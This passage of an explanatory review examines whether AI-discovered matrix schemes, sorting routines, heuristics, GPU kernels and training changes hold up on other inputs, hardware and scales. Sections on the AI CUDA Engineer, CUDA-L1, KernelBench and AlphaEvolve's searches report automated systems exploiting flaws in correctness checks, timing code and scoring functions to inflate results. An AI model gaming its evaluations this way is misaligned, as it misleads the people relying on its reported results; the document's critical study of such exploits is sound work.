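Mathematicians removed this limitation a month after the announcement. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, used the fact that invertible matrices $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ can be inserted so that the middle one cancels:

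$$(XAY^{-1})(YBZ^{-1}) = X(AB)Z^{-1}$$

This changes the coefficients of a scheme without changing the number of multiplications. By studying the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's scheme, they found a choice of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ that turned every coefficient into an ordinary fraction. The only division the new version needs is by 2, so it works with fractions, real numbers and whole-number arithmetic that wraps round at an odd number. It does not work in AlphaTensor's bit arithmetic, where 2 equals 0. They did the same for AlphaEvolve's 63-multiplication scheme for 3×4 and 4×7 matrices.

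Moran and colleagues later turned this construction into a general procedure that either finds a version without complex numbers or proves that no such change of coordinates gives one. They also showed that AlphaEvolve's schemes have no equivalent with whole-number coefficients.

Their procedure also helps settle what AlphaEvolve contributed. Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first method to reach 48 multiplications for complex matrices, but Igor Kaporin had published a 48-multiplication scheme six months earlier, in November 2024, which he found using numerical least squares. Moran and colleagues prove that Kaporin's scheme has no equivalent over the real numbers, while AlphaEvolve's does. The two schemes are therefore different, and AlphaEvolve's turned out to be more useful, although it took human work to show this.

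Other automated searches now find schemes in large numbers without a language model. Many of them use flips, which exchange parts between two pieces of a scheme that share a factor:

$$u\otimes v\otimes w + u\otimes v'\otimes w' = u\otimes (v+v')\otimes w + u\otimes v'\otimes (w'-w)$$

A flip always turns one correct scheme into another. Occasionally a piece becomes zero, and the scheme then needs one multiplication fewer. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) improved about thirty formats with flips. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) improved 79 and also found whole-number coefficients for 68 schemes that had needed fractions. Many flip searches run in bit arithmetic, where there are no signs to keep track of. A scheme found this way works for ordinary matrices only if whole-number or fractional coefficients can be recovered afterwards, a step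 that *Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) describes.

### Why fewer multiplications may not save time

A scheme also has to add, subtract and scale. If one round at 4×4 takes $a$ such operations, the total cost $T(n)$ of full recursion satisfies

$$T(n) = R\,T(n/4) + a\,(n/4)^2$$

$$T(n) = \left(1+\frac{a}{R-16}\right)n^{\log_4 R} - \frac{a}{R-16}\,n^2$$

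Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, worked on reducing $a$:

| Method | Other operations, $a$ | Leading term of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strassen–Winograd, 4×4 version | 156 | $5.73\,n^{2.807}$ |
| 48 multiplications, first fraction version | 315 | $10.84\,n^{2.792}$ |
| 48 multiplications, October 2026 | 204 | $7.38\,n^{2.792}$ |

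Based on these leading terms, the first fraction version overtakes Strassen–Winograd only for matrices with more than $10^{18}$ rows. The 2026 version does so at about 24 million rows, but a matrix that size would take up more than a petabyte at two bytes per entry. Another technique converts the matrices into a representation in which each round needs fewer additions, then converts the answer back at the end. This lowers the constants to 5.67 for the 48-multiplication algorithm and 5 for Strassen–Winograd, so the leading terms cross at about 4,500 rows. The conversions still add work at that size, so the real crossover is higher.

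These figures assume recursion down to single numbers, where an addition counts as much as a multiplication. A practical program would stop after one or two rounds of recursion and pass the blocks to an ordinary kernel. Compared with the 4×4 version of Strassen–Winograd, one round saves one multiplication of $b\times b$ blocks, or about $2b^3$ operations, but adds 48 operations on whole blocks, or $48b^2$. By this count, it reduces the total number of operations when $b$ exceeds 24, which means matrices with more than 96 rows.

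Memory traffic changes the answer again. Adding two blocks means reading both from memory and writing the result, so $b^2$ additions move about $3b^2$ numbers. A block multiplication does much more arithmetic on each number it loads. If a chip can do 500 operations in the time it takes to move one number, the 48 extra steps take as long as $48\times3\times500\,b^2 = 72{,}000\,b^2$ operations. The round then saves time only for $b$ above 36,000, or matrices with more than 144,000 rows. A good implementation would lower this threshold by combining several additions while the data are on the chip. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) list this scheduling problem as future work. Moran and colleagues note that fast multiplication methods are often slower than the classical one in practice.

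Fast schemes also lose precision, because they add large numbers that later cancel, and rounding errors can grow in the process. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) looked for the version of the 48-multiplication scheme with the smallest error growth. Their bound on the largest error grew as $n^{2.335}$ when they measured the inputs by the square root of the sum of squared entries, compared with $n^{2.628}$ for the first version with rational coefficients and $n^{2.772}$ for Strassen. Strassen still had a slightly better bound when they measured the inputs by their largest entry. In tests on random matrices, the new version was almost always the most accurate of the fast methods. But it takes 284 operations per round in addition to the 48 multiplications, compared with 204 for the version that needs the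 fewest.

AlphaTensor's team also optimized schemes directly for speed, scoring them by their running time on one GPU model and one TPU model. DeepMind reported that the best were 10 to 20% faster on large matrices than the usual methods on the same chips. The schemes are correct on any machine, but the speed measurements apply only to those two chips.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev, another DeepMind system, searched for short sequences of processor instructions that sort three, four or five numbers. General sorting functions split long lists into short ones, so they call these routines very often. As with matrix schemes, a finite check can prove a routine correct. If a routine only compares and moves numbers, its behaviour depends only on their order, and five numbers have 541 possible orders, including ties.

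In 2023, DeepMind reported that its AlphaDev system had found a routine that sorts three numbers in 17 instructions instead of 18. By then, LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, had adopted AlphaDev's routines in its C++ standard library. DeepMind measured speedups of up to 70% on very short lists but only about 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000 items. Part of the gain on short lists probably came from avoiding conditional jumps, a technique programmers already knew. Such jumps slow processors down on unpredictable data. The library used the new routines only to sort simple numeric types in their ordinary order, and kept its general code for everything else.

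Later in 2023, Cassio Neri beat AlphaDev's record with a routine for sorting three numbers, published in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. AlphaDev's version still sorts correctly.

### One size or every size

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems. They used it in two ways, depending on whether they wanted a proof that covers a single object or one that covers an infinite family of objects.

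In search mode, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for one good object of a fixed size. Each program receives the best object so far and has a limited time, for example 100 seconds, to improve it. In a result from AlphaEvolve's 2025 launch, this method found 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record. The distances between the spheres prove that the arrangement is valid, but we can't conclude anything about 12 dimensions from this. The program that found the arrangement also may not work well on other problems.

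In generalizer mode, a candidate program has to construct an object for any size it receives, and its score is an average over many sizes. One success was a construction of Kakeya sets in three dimensions. Here the coordinates of a point are whole numbers from 0 to $p-1$, with arithmetic that wraps round at a prime $p$. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to use as few of the $p^3$ points as possible. AlphaEvolve's construction gives sets of at most

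$$\frac{p^3}{4}+\frac{7p^2}{8}-\frac18$$

points. For $p=5$ this is 53 of the 125 points, and for $p=13$ it is 697 of 2,197.

AlphaEvolve had tested the construction only on a finite list of primes. A second system, Deep Think, then derived a proof for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and a third, AlphaProof, wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The improvement is slight, because the previous best bound had the same first two terms, but it holds for infinitely many primes. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves.

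AlphaEvolve did worse on two-dimensional Nikodym sets, in which every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. When $q$, the number of values each coordinate can take, is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$ of the $q^2$ points. AlphaEvolve's sets were valid at every size tested, but they left out only on the order of $q\log q$ points, which is far fewer when $q$ is large. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that a set of the known size existed, without saying how to build it, and it eventually found several. They could not have given it this hint for an open problem.

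In these experiments, AlphaEvolve's programs did better when one search covered many related sizes, which fits the results from learned optimizers. But showing AlphaEvolve previous solutions only for small sizes led to more general programs than showing it more data. Small cases can also mislead. When asked to reproduce a published Nikodym construction, AlphaEvolve eventually did so, then improved on it slightly with tricks that happened to work for small primes.

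Exact checks also have to test the intended statement. Georgiev and colleagues describe searches that exploited loopholes, for instance when the scoring code checked a condition such as positivity only at selected points.

### Heuristics and their test inputs

FunSearch's bin-packing rules generalize well in one respect but fail in another. In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives, with the aim of using few bins. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch evolved a scoring rule that does this only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise tends to leave more space for later items.

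In one experiment, the FunSearch team evolved a bin-packing rule on sets of 5,000 items and tested it on sets of 100,000. It used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for the best-fit heuristic. The rule therefore transferred to a problem twenty times larger, but with item sizes drawn from the same distribution.

*Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested bin-packing rules written by language models on a broad collection of benchmark problems with different mixes of items. Most did not generalise well, while simple older rules did. Best fit, an older rule, is also proven never to use more than 1.7 times the smallest possible number of bins, whatever the items. FunSearch's rules have no such guarantee, so someone with a new mix of items would have to test them again.

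Google's data-centre rule solves a similar problem with two resources. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept more jobs even if its processors are half idle, and the idle part is then stranded. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a new job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule scores the machine as

$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

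and prefers the highest score. A job that would take 20% of both resources scores −2.4, while one that would take 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75. The two fractions penalise a lopsided fit. The first two terms favour machines with more room to spare, so a balanced fit that would take 90% of both scores only −3.8.

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule cannot send a job to a machine unable to run it, because Google's scheduler first removes those machines from the list. The 0.7% saving Google measured after deployment agreed with the earlier test on unseen workloads. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year, so the gain has held up over time. But the benefit depends on the jobs. The rule is based only on processors and memory, so it could do poorly where another resource, such as network capacity, runs out first.

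In a progress report of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues list many more uses of AlphaEvolve:

| Use | Reported result | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Spanner database | 20% less extra data written per request | Google only |
| Compiled software | Nearly 9% less storage | Google only |
| Circuits for Google's quantum processor | 10 times lower error | Google only |
| Power-grid model | Feasible solutions up from 14% to over 88% | Google only |
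| DNA sequencing | 30% fewer variant-detection errors | Google; PacBio confirms better accuracy without giving a figure |
| Schrödinger's molecular models | About 4 times faster to train and run | Google; a Schrödinger employee confirms a speedup without giving a figure |
| FM Logistic's delivery routes | 10.4% more efficient | Google, for a named customer |
| One of Klarna's largest models | Training speed doubled | Google, for a named customer |

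Google published all of these figures without test data or error ranges, and most of the baselines are unclear. A doubling of training speed could come from a new idea or from fixing a slow program. The baseline also matters for an earlier hardware result, in which AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a TPU arithmetic circuit and engineers confirmed that the circuit still computed the same function. According to Novikov and colleagues, the software Google uses at a later stage of chip design independently found the same simplification.

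AlphaEvolve's search procedure worked on databases, delivery routes and quantum circuits, which is good evidence that the procedure is general. It is much weaker evidence that the individual discoveries are general, because each came from a search on its own problem and the report describes no tests of them on other problems.

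## Do machine-written kernels stay fast and correct on other inputs and hardware?

Machine-written kernels have mostly stayed correct when researchers moved them to another GPU, but their speed advantage can grow, shrink or disappear. New input sizes are riskier, because a kernel that passes every test at one size can crash or return wrong numbers at another. For a new chip, the evidence favours rerunning the search over reusing the finished kernel, although direct comparisons are missing.

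### What does a kernel's speed depend on?

A GPU has a large main memory and many small processors, often more than a hundred, each with a little fast memory of its own. Fetching a number from main memory takes much longer than multiplying it, so a good kernel uses each number many times once it has loaded it. For a matrix multiplication, the kernel cuts the output into tiles, and each processor computes one tile at a time. A tile with $m$ rows and $n$ columns needs $m$ rows of the first matrix and $n$ columns of the second. If each of these has $k$ entries, the number of operations per number loaded is

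$$\frac{2mnk}{mk+nk} = \frac{2mn}{m+n}$$

This is 16 for a 16×16 tile and 128 for a 128×128 tile, so larger tiles help until they no longer fit in the fast memory.

The best tile size also depends on the shape of the matrix. Suppose a chip has 132 processors and the output is 2,048×2,048. Dividing the output into 128×128 tiles gives 256 tiles, which take two rounds and keep nearly every processor busy. If one side grows to 2,176, there are 272 tiles, and the last eight need a third round. The work grows by 6%, but the time grows by about half. On a chip with 108 processors, even the original matrix would take three rounds. Kernel writers can reduce this effect, but they can't remove it for every shape.

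Numerical precision and memory layout also affect speed. 8-bit numbers take half the space of 16-bit ones, so a tile twice as large fits in the same memory. GPUs can load 16 bytes at once if the data start at a multiple of 16 bytes. Rows of 1,000 32-bit numbers meet this condition, but rows of 1,001 don't.

A programmer who knows the shape in advance can fix these choices in the code. According to *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), this is the main reason hand-written kernels outperform general libraries, and a benchmark that tested them on other shapes would measure robustness instead of the quality of the optimisation. This objection is fair if the user's shapes never change. But a program that serves a language model receives texts of all lengths, so it needs a kernel that is fast on many shapes or a rule for adapting the kernel to each one.

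### AlphaEvolve's tiling rule

AlphaEvolve found a rule that chooses a tile size from the shape of the matrices, for a matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. Engineers had previously tuned the tiles by search, which they had to repeat whenever a shape changed, or spent months writing a rule by hand. Novikov and colleagues timed each candidate rule on real TPUs using half of the kernel users' matrix shapes and held out the other half.

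The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the rule experts had written. Novikov and colleagues don't give separate averages for the seen and unseen halves of the shapes, so it is unclear whether the rule did worse on the unseen half. But Google deployed the rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

These two figures give a rough estimate of how much of Gemini's training time the kernel takes. If it takes a share $f$ of the total and becomes $s$ times as fast, the total falls by

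$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With $s = 1.23$ and a saving of 0.01, the kernel's share of training time, $f$, is about 5.3%. If "23% faster" means 23% less time, $f$ is 4.3%. The 1% saving is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. On the central estimate, even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, which computes attention tile by tile to avoid storing the full table of attention weights. AlphaEvolve edited code that a compiler had already optimised, for one configuration of a Transformer that runs on GPUs. The kernel became 32% faster, and the steps that prepare its inputs and process its outputs became 15% faster.

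Unlike the tiling rule, these edits could affect correctness. During the search, AlphaEvolve compared each version with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Few machine-written kernels have such a strong guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover speed, which the team reports only for the one configuration.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

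In early 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code, but outsiders failed to reproduce them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company acknowledged the search had found a flaw in the test program that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologised, repaired the test and promised a revised paper.

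Later that year, the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), introduced a stricter benchmark called robust-kbench. It runs each kernel from several starting states and on several input settings, and times it in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients.

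Lange and colleagues also returned to *KernelBench* (2025), an older benchmark of 250 tasks ranging from single operations to whole networks. Their improved system averaged a speedup of 3.13 on the 200 simpler tasks, but the average fell to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with known flaws, such as outputs that barely depend on the input. The flawed tasks therefore accounted for about three quarters of the apparent gain. A later comparison in *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists the AI CUDA Engineer at 82% correct and an average speedup of 1.36 on the KernelBench tasks that chain several operations.

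Sakana's problem also occurred in *CUDA-L1* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write fast kernels. Of the first 250 kernels, 82 exploited a flaw in the timing code. The average speedup appeared to be 18x, but after the researchers fixed the timing and added other safeguards, the average was 3.12x and the median 1.42x. The Stanford lab that created KernelBench warns in *KernelBench v0.1* that new exploits keep appearing after researchers block the known ones.

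### Other input shapes

Kernels process numbers in fixed-size blocks and often have to pad the last block to fill it. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-written kernel that was meant to average the exponentials of its inputs. The kernel padded the last block with zeros before taking the exponential, so each padded position added $e^0 = 1$ to the sum. With blocks of 1,024 numbers, this mistake would have no effect on 2,048 inputs but would add 48 to the sum for 2,000 inputs.

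A test at one convenient size can easily miss faulty handling of the last block. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), a group of kernels with this fault passed all 10 tests at regular sizes but failed 6 of 10 at sizes chosen to fall on block boundaries. The researchers used kernels they had labelled as faulty, so these figures measure the weakness of the test, not how often language models make the mistake.

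A kernel can lose speed on new inputs even if its answers stay correct. Lange and colleagues optimised each kernel for one input shape and then timed it on others. Two simple kernels, one for normalisation and one for a small layer with ReLU, lost some of their speed advantage on the new shapes, while a kernel for a ResNet block kept its advantage. This may be because simple operations leave little to gain except by fitting the code to a particular size, but three examples are too few to establish this.

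NVIDIA's attention kernels provide the most thorough test of new input shapes. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 spent seven days working on an attention kernel for NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell-generation GPU. The agent tried more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. Its kernel competed with NVIDIA's own cuDNN library and FlashAttention-4, both of which experts had spent months optimising.

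The search scored each version of the kernel on four text lengths, from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, each with and without a causal mask, which stops a token from using later ones. Batches held fewer texts as the texts got longer, so each batch always totaled 32,768 tokens. With the mask, the final kernel was 0.4 to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. Without it, the kernel was 1.8 to 2.4% faster than cuDNN on long texts and roughly as fast as cuDNN and FlashAttention-4 on short ones.

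The team then measured 80 settings, with texts of 1,024 to 131,072 tokens and batches of 1 to 16. Only eight of these had been part of the search. They also tested a version for grouped-query attention, in which several queries share the same keys and values:

| Kernel | Compared with | Average lead over 80 settings | Settings in which it was faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | cuDNN | 9.97% | 68 |
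| Ordinary attention | FlashAttention-4 | 3.03% | 74 |
| Grouped-query attention | cuDNN | 7.07% | 75 |
| Grouped-query attention | FlashAttention-4 | 2.45% | 68 |

The kernels kept a lead on most of the new shapes, which is good evidence that the search had found more than tricks for eight settings. The larger lead over cuDNN isn't evidence that the new kernel improved on unfamiliar inputs, because cuDNN was evidently weak on some of them. On the two longest text lengths with batches of 4 or more, the new kernel for ordinary attention beat cuDNN by 21 to 24% but FlashAttention-4 by only 1 to 3%. FlashAttention-4 is therefore the better baseline. The 80 settings varied only text length, batch size and masking, so they don't show how the kernels perform with other numerical formats or vector sizes.

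### Kernels inside complete models

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether faster kernels make a whole model faster. Five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, spent a total of 6,900 hours on a B200 GPU rewriting the kernels of 11 models, including language models, image generators and object detectors. Each agent had to beat the kernels that production software already uses, on up to five input cases from real runs for each operation.

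Four of the agents achieved average speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x on kernels tested separately. When the researchers put each agent's winning kernels into the models unchanged, only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly. Of the failures with an identified cause, 86% came from conflicts with the compiler or from crashes on shapes that the kernel tests had not included. Other sets of kernels passed every separate test but spoiled the model's output, for example by making an image generator produce only textures.

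After removing the kernels that failed, Oliaro and colleagues measured speedups of 0.96 to 1.25 times for complete models, averaged across types of model. As with AlphaEvolve's tiling rule, speeding up a kernel saves little if the kernel takes up little of the total time. The object detector YOLOv10, where the rewritten kernels took up most of the time, ran up to 2.2 times as fast. Language models stayed within 6% of their original speed.

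Kernels can also interfere with one another. The agents had produced 71 successful kernels for whole layers, but 26 of these gave wrong results when they ran on top of the same agent's kernels for smaller operations. When the agents rewrote the layer kernels with the smaller ones already in place, they produced 80 that were correct and faster, compared with 45 from combining kernels written separately.

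Results on separate kernels also did not predict which agent would do best in complete models. Claude Code matched or beat a system called KDA in the separate tests, but KDA's kernels worked in all 11 models after the repairs and Claude Code's in only six. Both used the same Claude model, but KDA added a planning and review process, which may have caught problems that the separate tests missed.

### Other chips

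CUDA-L1 tuned its kernels on NVIDIA's A100 and then ran them unchanged on four other GPUs. In the table below, "compiled PyTorch" means the same PyTorch code after PyTorch's own compiler has optimised it.

| GPU | Median speedup over plain PyTorch | Median speedup over compiled PyTorch | Correct, out of 250 | Faster than plain PyTorch by over 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (used in the search) | 1.42 | 1.72 | 249 | 226 |
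| RTX 3090 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 242 | 201 |
| H100 | 1.32 | 1.92 | 250 | 218 |
| H20 | 1.34 | 2.04 | 247 | 226 |
| L40 | 1.31 | 1.82 | 248 | 215 |

More than 96% of the kernels were correct on every GPU. Their median gain over plain PyTorch fell from 42% to between 18% and 34% on the four new GPUs, but their median speedup over compiled PyTorch rose on three of them. Speedup also depends on the baseline, which runs better on some chips than on others. The tasks came from KernelBench, which has flaws and uses only one input size per task, so the table covers other chips but not other input shapes.

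Wang and colleagues found larger differences when they ran kernels from several language-model systems on six NVIDIA GPUs. They measured each kernel's speedup over PyTorch on each GPU, then divided its best speedup by its worst. The median ratio was 2.15 and the highest was 21.4. PyTorch was faster than 18% of the correct kernels on the A100 and 76% on the L20. The median speedup across all the GPUs was 1.0008, so the kernels typically ran at about the same speed as PyTorch and had little speed advantage to lose. No system solved any task that involved converting numbers to lower precision, so the study can't show whether such kernels transfer.

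An early test in *KernelBench* suggests that kernels written without information about the chip can do about equally well on two GPUs. In the most successful group of kernels for tasks that chain several operations, 42% were correct and faster than PyTorch on an H100, and 38% were on an A100. But these totals could be similar even if individual kernels performed very differently on the two GPUs, and code that isn't tuned to one chip should lose less speed on another.

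One of the changes that NVIDIA's agent made illustrates how closely a highly tuned kernel can fit its chip. Each processor on a Blackwell GPU has a fixed budget of 2,048 registers, its fastest storage, to divide among groups of threads. FlashAttention-4 gives 192 to each of eight groups, 80 to each of four and 48 to each of another four. The agent noticed that the middle set was running out of space and changed the numbers to 184, 88 and 56. Both versions use exactly 2,048:

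$$8\times192+4\times80+4\times48 = 8\times184+4\times88+4\times56 = 2{,}048$$

This made attention without a mask 2.1% faster and had no measurable effect on attention with one. There is no reason to expect the same split to be best on a chip with a different budget, or even in another kernel on the same chip. Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA leave for future work the question of how well such optimisations transfer between chip generations.

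### Reusing the kernel or repeating the search

Repeating the search has produced competitive kernels on several chips. In *Ave* (2026), researchers who had also worked with AMD's MI300X extended their system to NVIDIA's H200, where a GPT model optimised three types of kernel. These kernels ran at 98 to 100% of the speed of expert-written libraries. People still had to write the support for the new chip but didn't have to tune each kernel by hand.

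NVIDIA's team also ran new searches for other operations and GPUs. On the B300, another Blackwell chip, week-long searches produced one kernel that was up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source library and another that took about 5% less time than NVIDIA's own. On the older H100, with about 11 hours per task, one kernel beat the expert-written reference on 60.4% of its workloads but another did so on only 10.5%, so a new search doesn't guarantee a kernel worth using.

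Searching again over a few settings, such as tile sizes, is often enough to keep a kernel fast on different hardware, without changing the rest of the program. Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025), in *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning*, did this for language-model kernels on GPUs from different manufacturers, with no code changes by hand. In the best case, their kernels outperformed the manufacturers' optimised versions by 230%. Tuning for many matrix shapes can help even on one chip. *CUDA-L2* (2025) reports matrix multiplication kernels for 1,000 configurations on the A100 that were on average 11.4% faster than a version of NVIDIA's library that already tunes itself.

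A new kernel search has to include measurements on the target. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked language models to write kernels for specific input sizes without letting them time and improve the results. Across ten sizes, the models kept choosing the same few tile settings, and three values accounted for up to 78% of the matrix multiplication kernels. The kernels were about as likely to be correct at any size, but the models had hardly adapted them to the requested size.

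An agent can also adapt a finished kernel to a new task. NVIDIA's agent took seven days to develop its kernel for ordinary attention. That kernel could not handle grouped-query attention unchanged, but the agent adapted it in about 30 minutes, and the adapted version beat cuDNN by up to 7.0% and FlashAttention-4 by up to 9.3%.

None of these studies compares an old kernel with a newly searched one on the same new chip, so the benefit of searching again remains unmeasured. That comparison would need the same tasks and baseline, and a fixed search budget. The CUDA-L1 researchers expect versions trained for each GPU to be faster than their transferred kernels and plan to release some.

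A new search is often cheap enough to be worth trying. Lange and colleagues spent about $5 per kernel on language models and less than two hours on four GPUs, which would add at most $16 at $2 per GPU-hour. Cutting 1% from the $2.75 million cost of training Olmo 3 would save $27,500, enough for about 1,300 such searches. A week-long search like NVIDIA's is worthwhile only for a more heavily used kernel.

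## Do the findings of research agents survive longer and larger training?

Changes found by research agents have survived moderate increases in model size and training length, but complete programs tuned for short runs have not. In the best-documented success, about 20 changes that an agent found on a 12-layer language model cut the training time of a 24-layer one by 11%. In a stricter test, six programs that had done well in ten-minute searches all did worse than the unmodified starting program after an hour. The few tests in real products have had results ranging from small gains to no measurable effect.

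### From 12 layers to 24

In March 2026, Karpathy ran a private version of *autoresearch* on nanochat, his small open codebase for training a chat model. The agent worked on a 12-layer model for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. If the experiments ran one after another, each took about four minutes on average.

Karpathy described the main changes in a post that gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) summarises:

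- The model scaled its queries and keys to a fixed length but had no multiplier to sharpen the resulting attention weights.
- Its value embeddings, extra tables that give attention a vector for each token, had no regularisation to keep them from overfitting.
- Some layers could look back only over a short stretch of text, and the agent lengthened it.
- AdamW's averaging factors, the weight decay schedule and the initial weights needed adjusting.

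The missing multiplier shows how small such a fix can be. Attention turns scores into weights by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, they get 73% and 27% of the weight. Multiplying the scores by 1.5 changes this to 82% and 18%, so the model can concentrate more on the relevant token.

Karpathy then applied all the changes to a 24-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2 on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, scores 0.2565 and took 168 hours to train on 32 TPU chips.

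| | Before | With the agent's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 2.02 hours | 1.80 hours |
| Training tokens per parameter | 9.5 | 8.7 |
| Repeated runs | 7 | 5 |
| Average CORE score | 0.2571 | 0.2690 |
| Validation bits per byte | 0.71854 | 0.71808 |

Luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. CORE is noisy, and three of the seven earlier runs missed GPT-2's score, but the average rose by 0.0119, about four times the standard error if the new runs varied as much as the old ones. The new model also matched the old one's validation loss with 8% fewer tokens per parameter. Training on fewer tokens accounts for most of the saved time, and faster processing of each token probably accounts for the rest. Karpathy could have shortened the run further if the CORE score were his only target, but he also wanted the validation loss to stay below the earlier record's.

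### What does doubling the depth test?

In nanochat, depth is the one setting that users normally choose. The code calculates the model's width, learning rates, weight decay and training length from it. The model card *d16_235m_seed6* lists widths of 768 for 12 layers and 1,280 for 20, so each layer adds 64 to the width. A Transformer with $L$ layers of width $d$ has roughly

$$12\,L\,d^2$$

weights in those layers. Doubling the depth also doubles the width, which multiplies this number by eight. The total grows less, because much of a small model consists of tables with one row per token in the vocabulary. It is 286 million parameters for the 12-layer model on that card and 1.38 billion for *nanochat-d24* (2026), a 24-layer port of the code with the agent's changes.

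Nanochat sets the number of training tokens in proportion to the number of parameters outside the embeddings, so a larger model also trains on more text. The move to 24 layers therefore increased training computation by a factor of several dozen. The changes still helped when model size and training length increased together.

Some settings fail on larger models, including ones chosen by people. Karpathy tuned nanochat's batch size to about 0.5 million tokens on the 12-layer model. He later found that a 26-layer model did better with a million, and correcting this helped cut the record from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. He then added a formula that sets the batch size from the model's depth. Without it, a search on the small model would probably have kept choosing batches too small for the large one.

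Five-minute runs favour small batches. According to Garry's List, the first change the agent kept in another of Karpathy's runs halved the batch so that more steps would fit into the time limit. Short runs also favour shallower models. The New Guard, a hobbyist site, ran *autoresearch* on a consumer GPU and found that deeper models performed worse because they completed fewer steps. Neither result shows which batch size or depth would be best with an hour of training.

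The 24-layer test did not vary the data, the codebase or the type of GPU. It also measured all the changes together, so a harmful one could have gone unnoticed among the helpful ones. Prime Intellect, an AI company that had agents compete at training a small language model quickly, found components that slowed training when it removed the parts of its winning programs one at a time. In the most thorough round, dropping such components saved about 20 training steps.

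Even the larger model is very small. It trained for 1.8 hours on eight GPUs, or 14.4 GPU-hours, while the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The record therefore supports using the changes in nanochat models of similar size, but a laboratory training a frontier model would have to test them again.

One Hacker News commenter questioned whether a language model was needed at all, arguing that conventional tuning would have found most of the changes much faster. According to gu-log, Karpathy himself did not consider the changes novel research. For the second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small language model quickly. The agent produced more tuning and two changes to the architecture. The smear gate mixes each token's vector with the previous token's, and backout lets the model subtract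 an earlier layer's output before it makes its prediction. Karpathy says in Hacker News comments that this round cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours.

Because the agent had drawn on another codebase, that second result is weaker evidence of machine discovery, but it is useful evidence of transfer. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, still counts the nanochat speedups as anecdotal evidence of how much agents accelerate AI research. Later systems have also competed on the five-minute task itself. The system in *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a statistical model that predicts which candidates are worth running. From the same starting point, it reduced the validation loss 2.4 times as much as a search by a language model alone. It is therefore a better search method for that task, but we can't infer from this how the resulting programs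 would do in longer runs.

### Nine objectives in Auto-Research Arena

Auto-Research Arena, published in October 2026, tested longer training directly. Chen and colleagues took the small language model from *autoresearch* and defined nine separate searches. Each one minimises a resource while keeping the model's quality above a threshold and other costs within limits:

$$\min_p\ \text{Target}_j(p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{BPB}(p) < 1.05,\quad \text{Resources}_j(p) \le b_j$$

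Here $p$ is a program, $j$ is the objective and $b_j$ is the set of limits on other resources. The threshold of 1.05 bits per byte is slightly looser than the starting program's score, which leaves room to change the design. Each search was limited to 100 experiments, each training for at most ten minutes on one A100 GPU. The table shows the best results with Claude Opus 5.

| What the search minimised | Starting program | Best result |
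|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 13.2 million |
| Training tokens to reach the threshold | 399 million | 152 million |
| Optimizer updates to reach the threshold | 761 | 267 |
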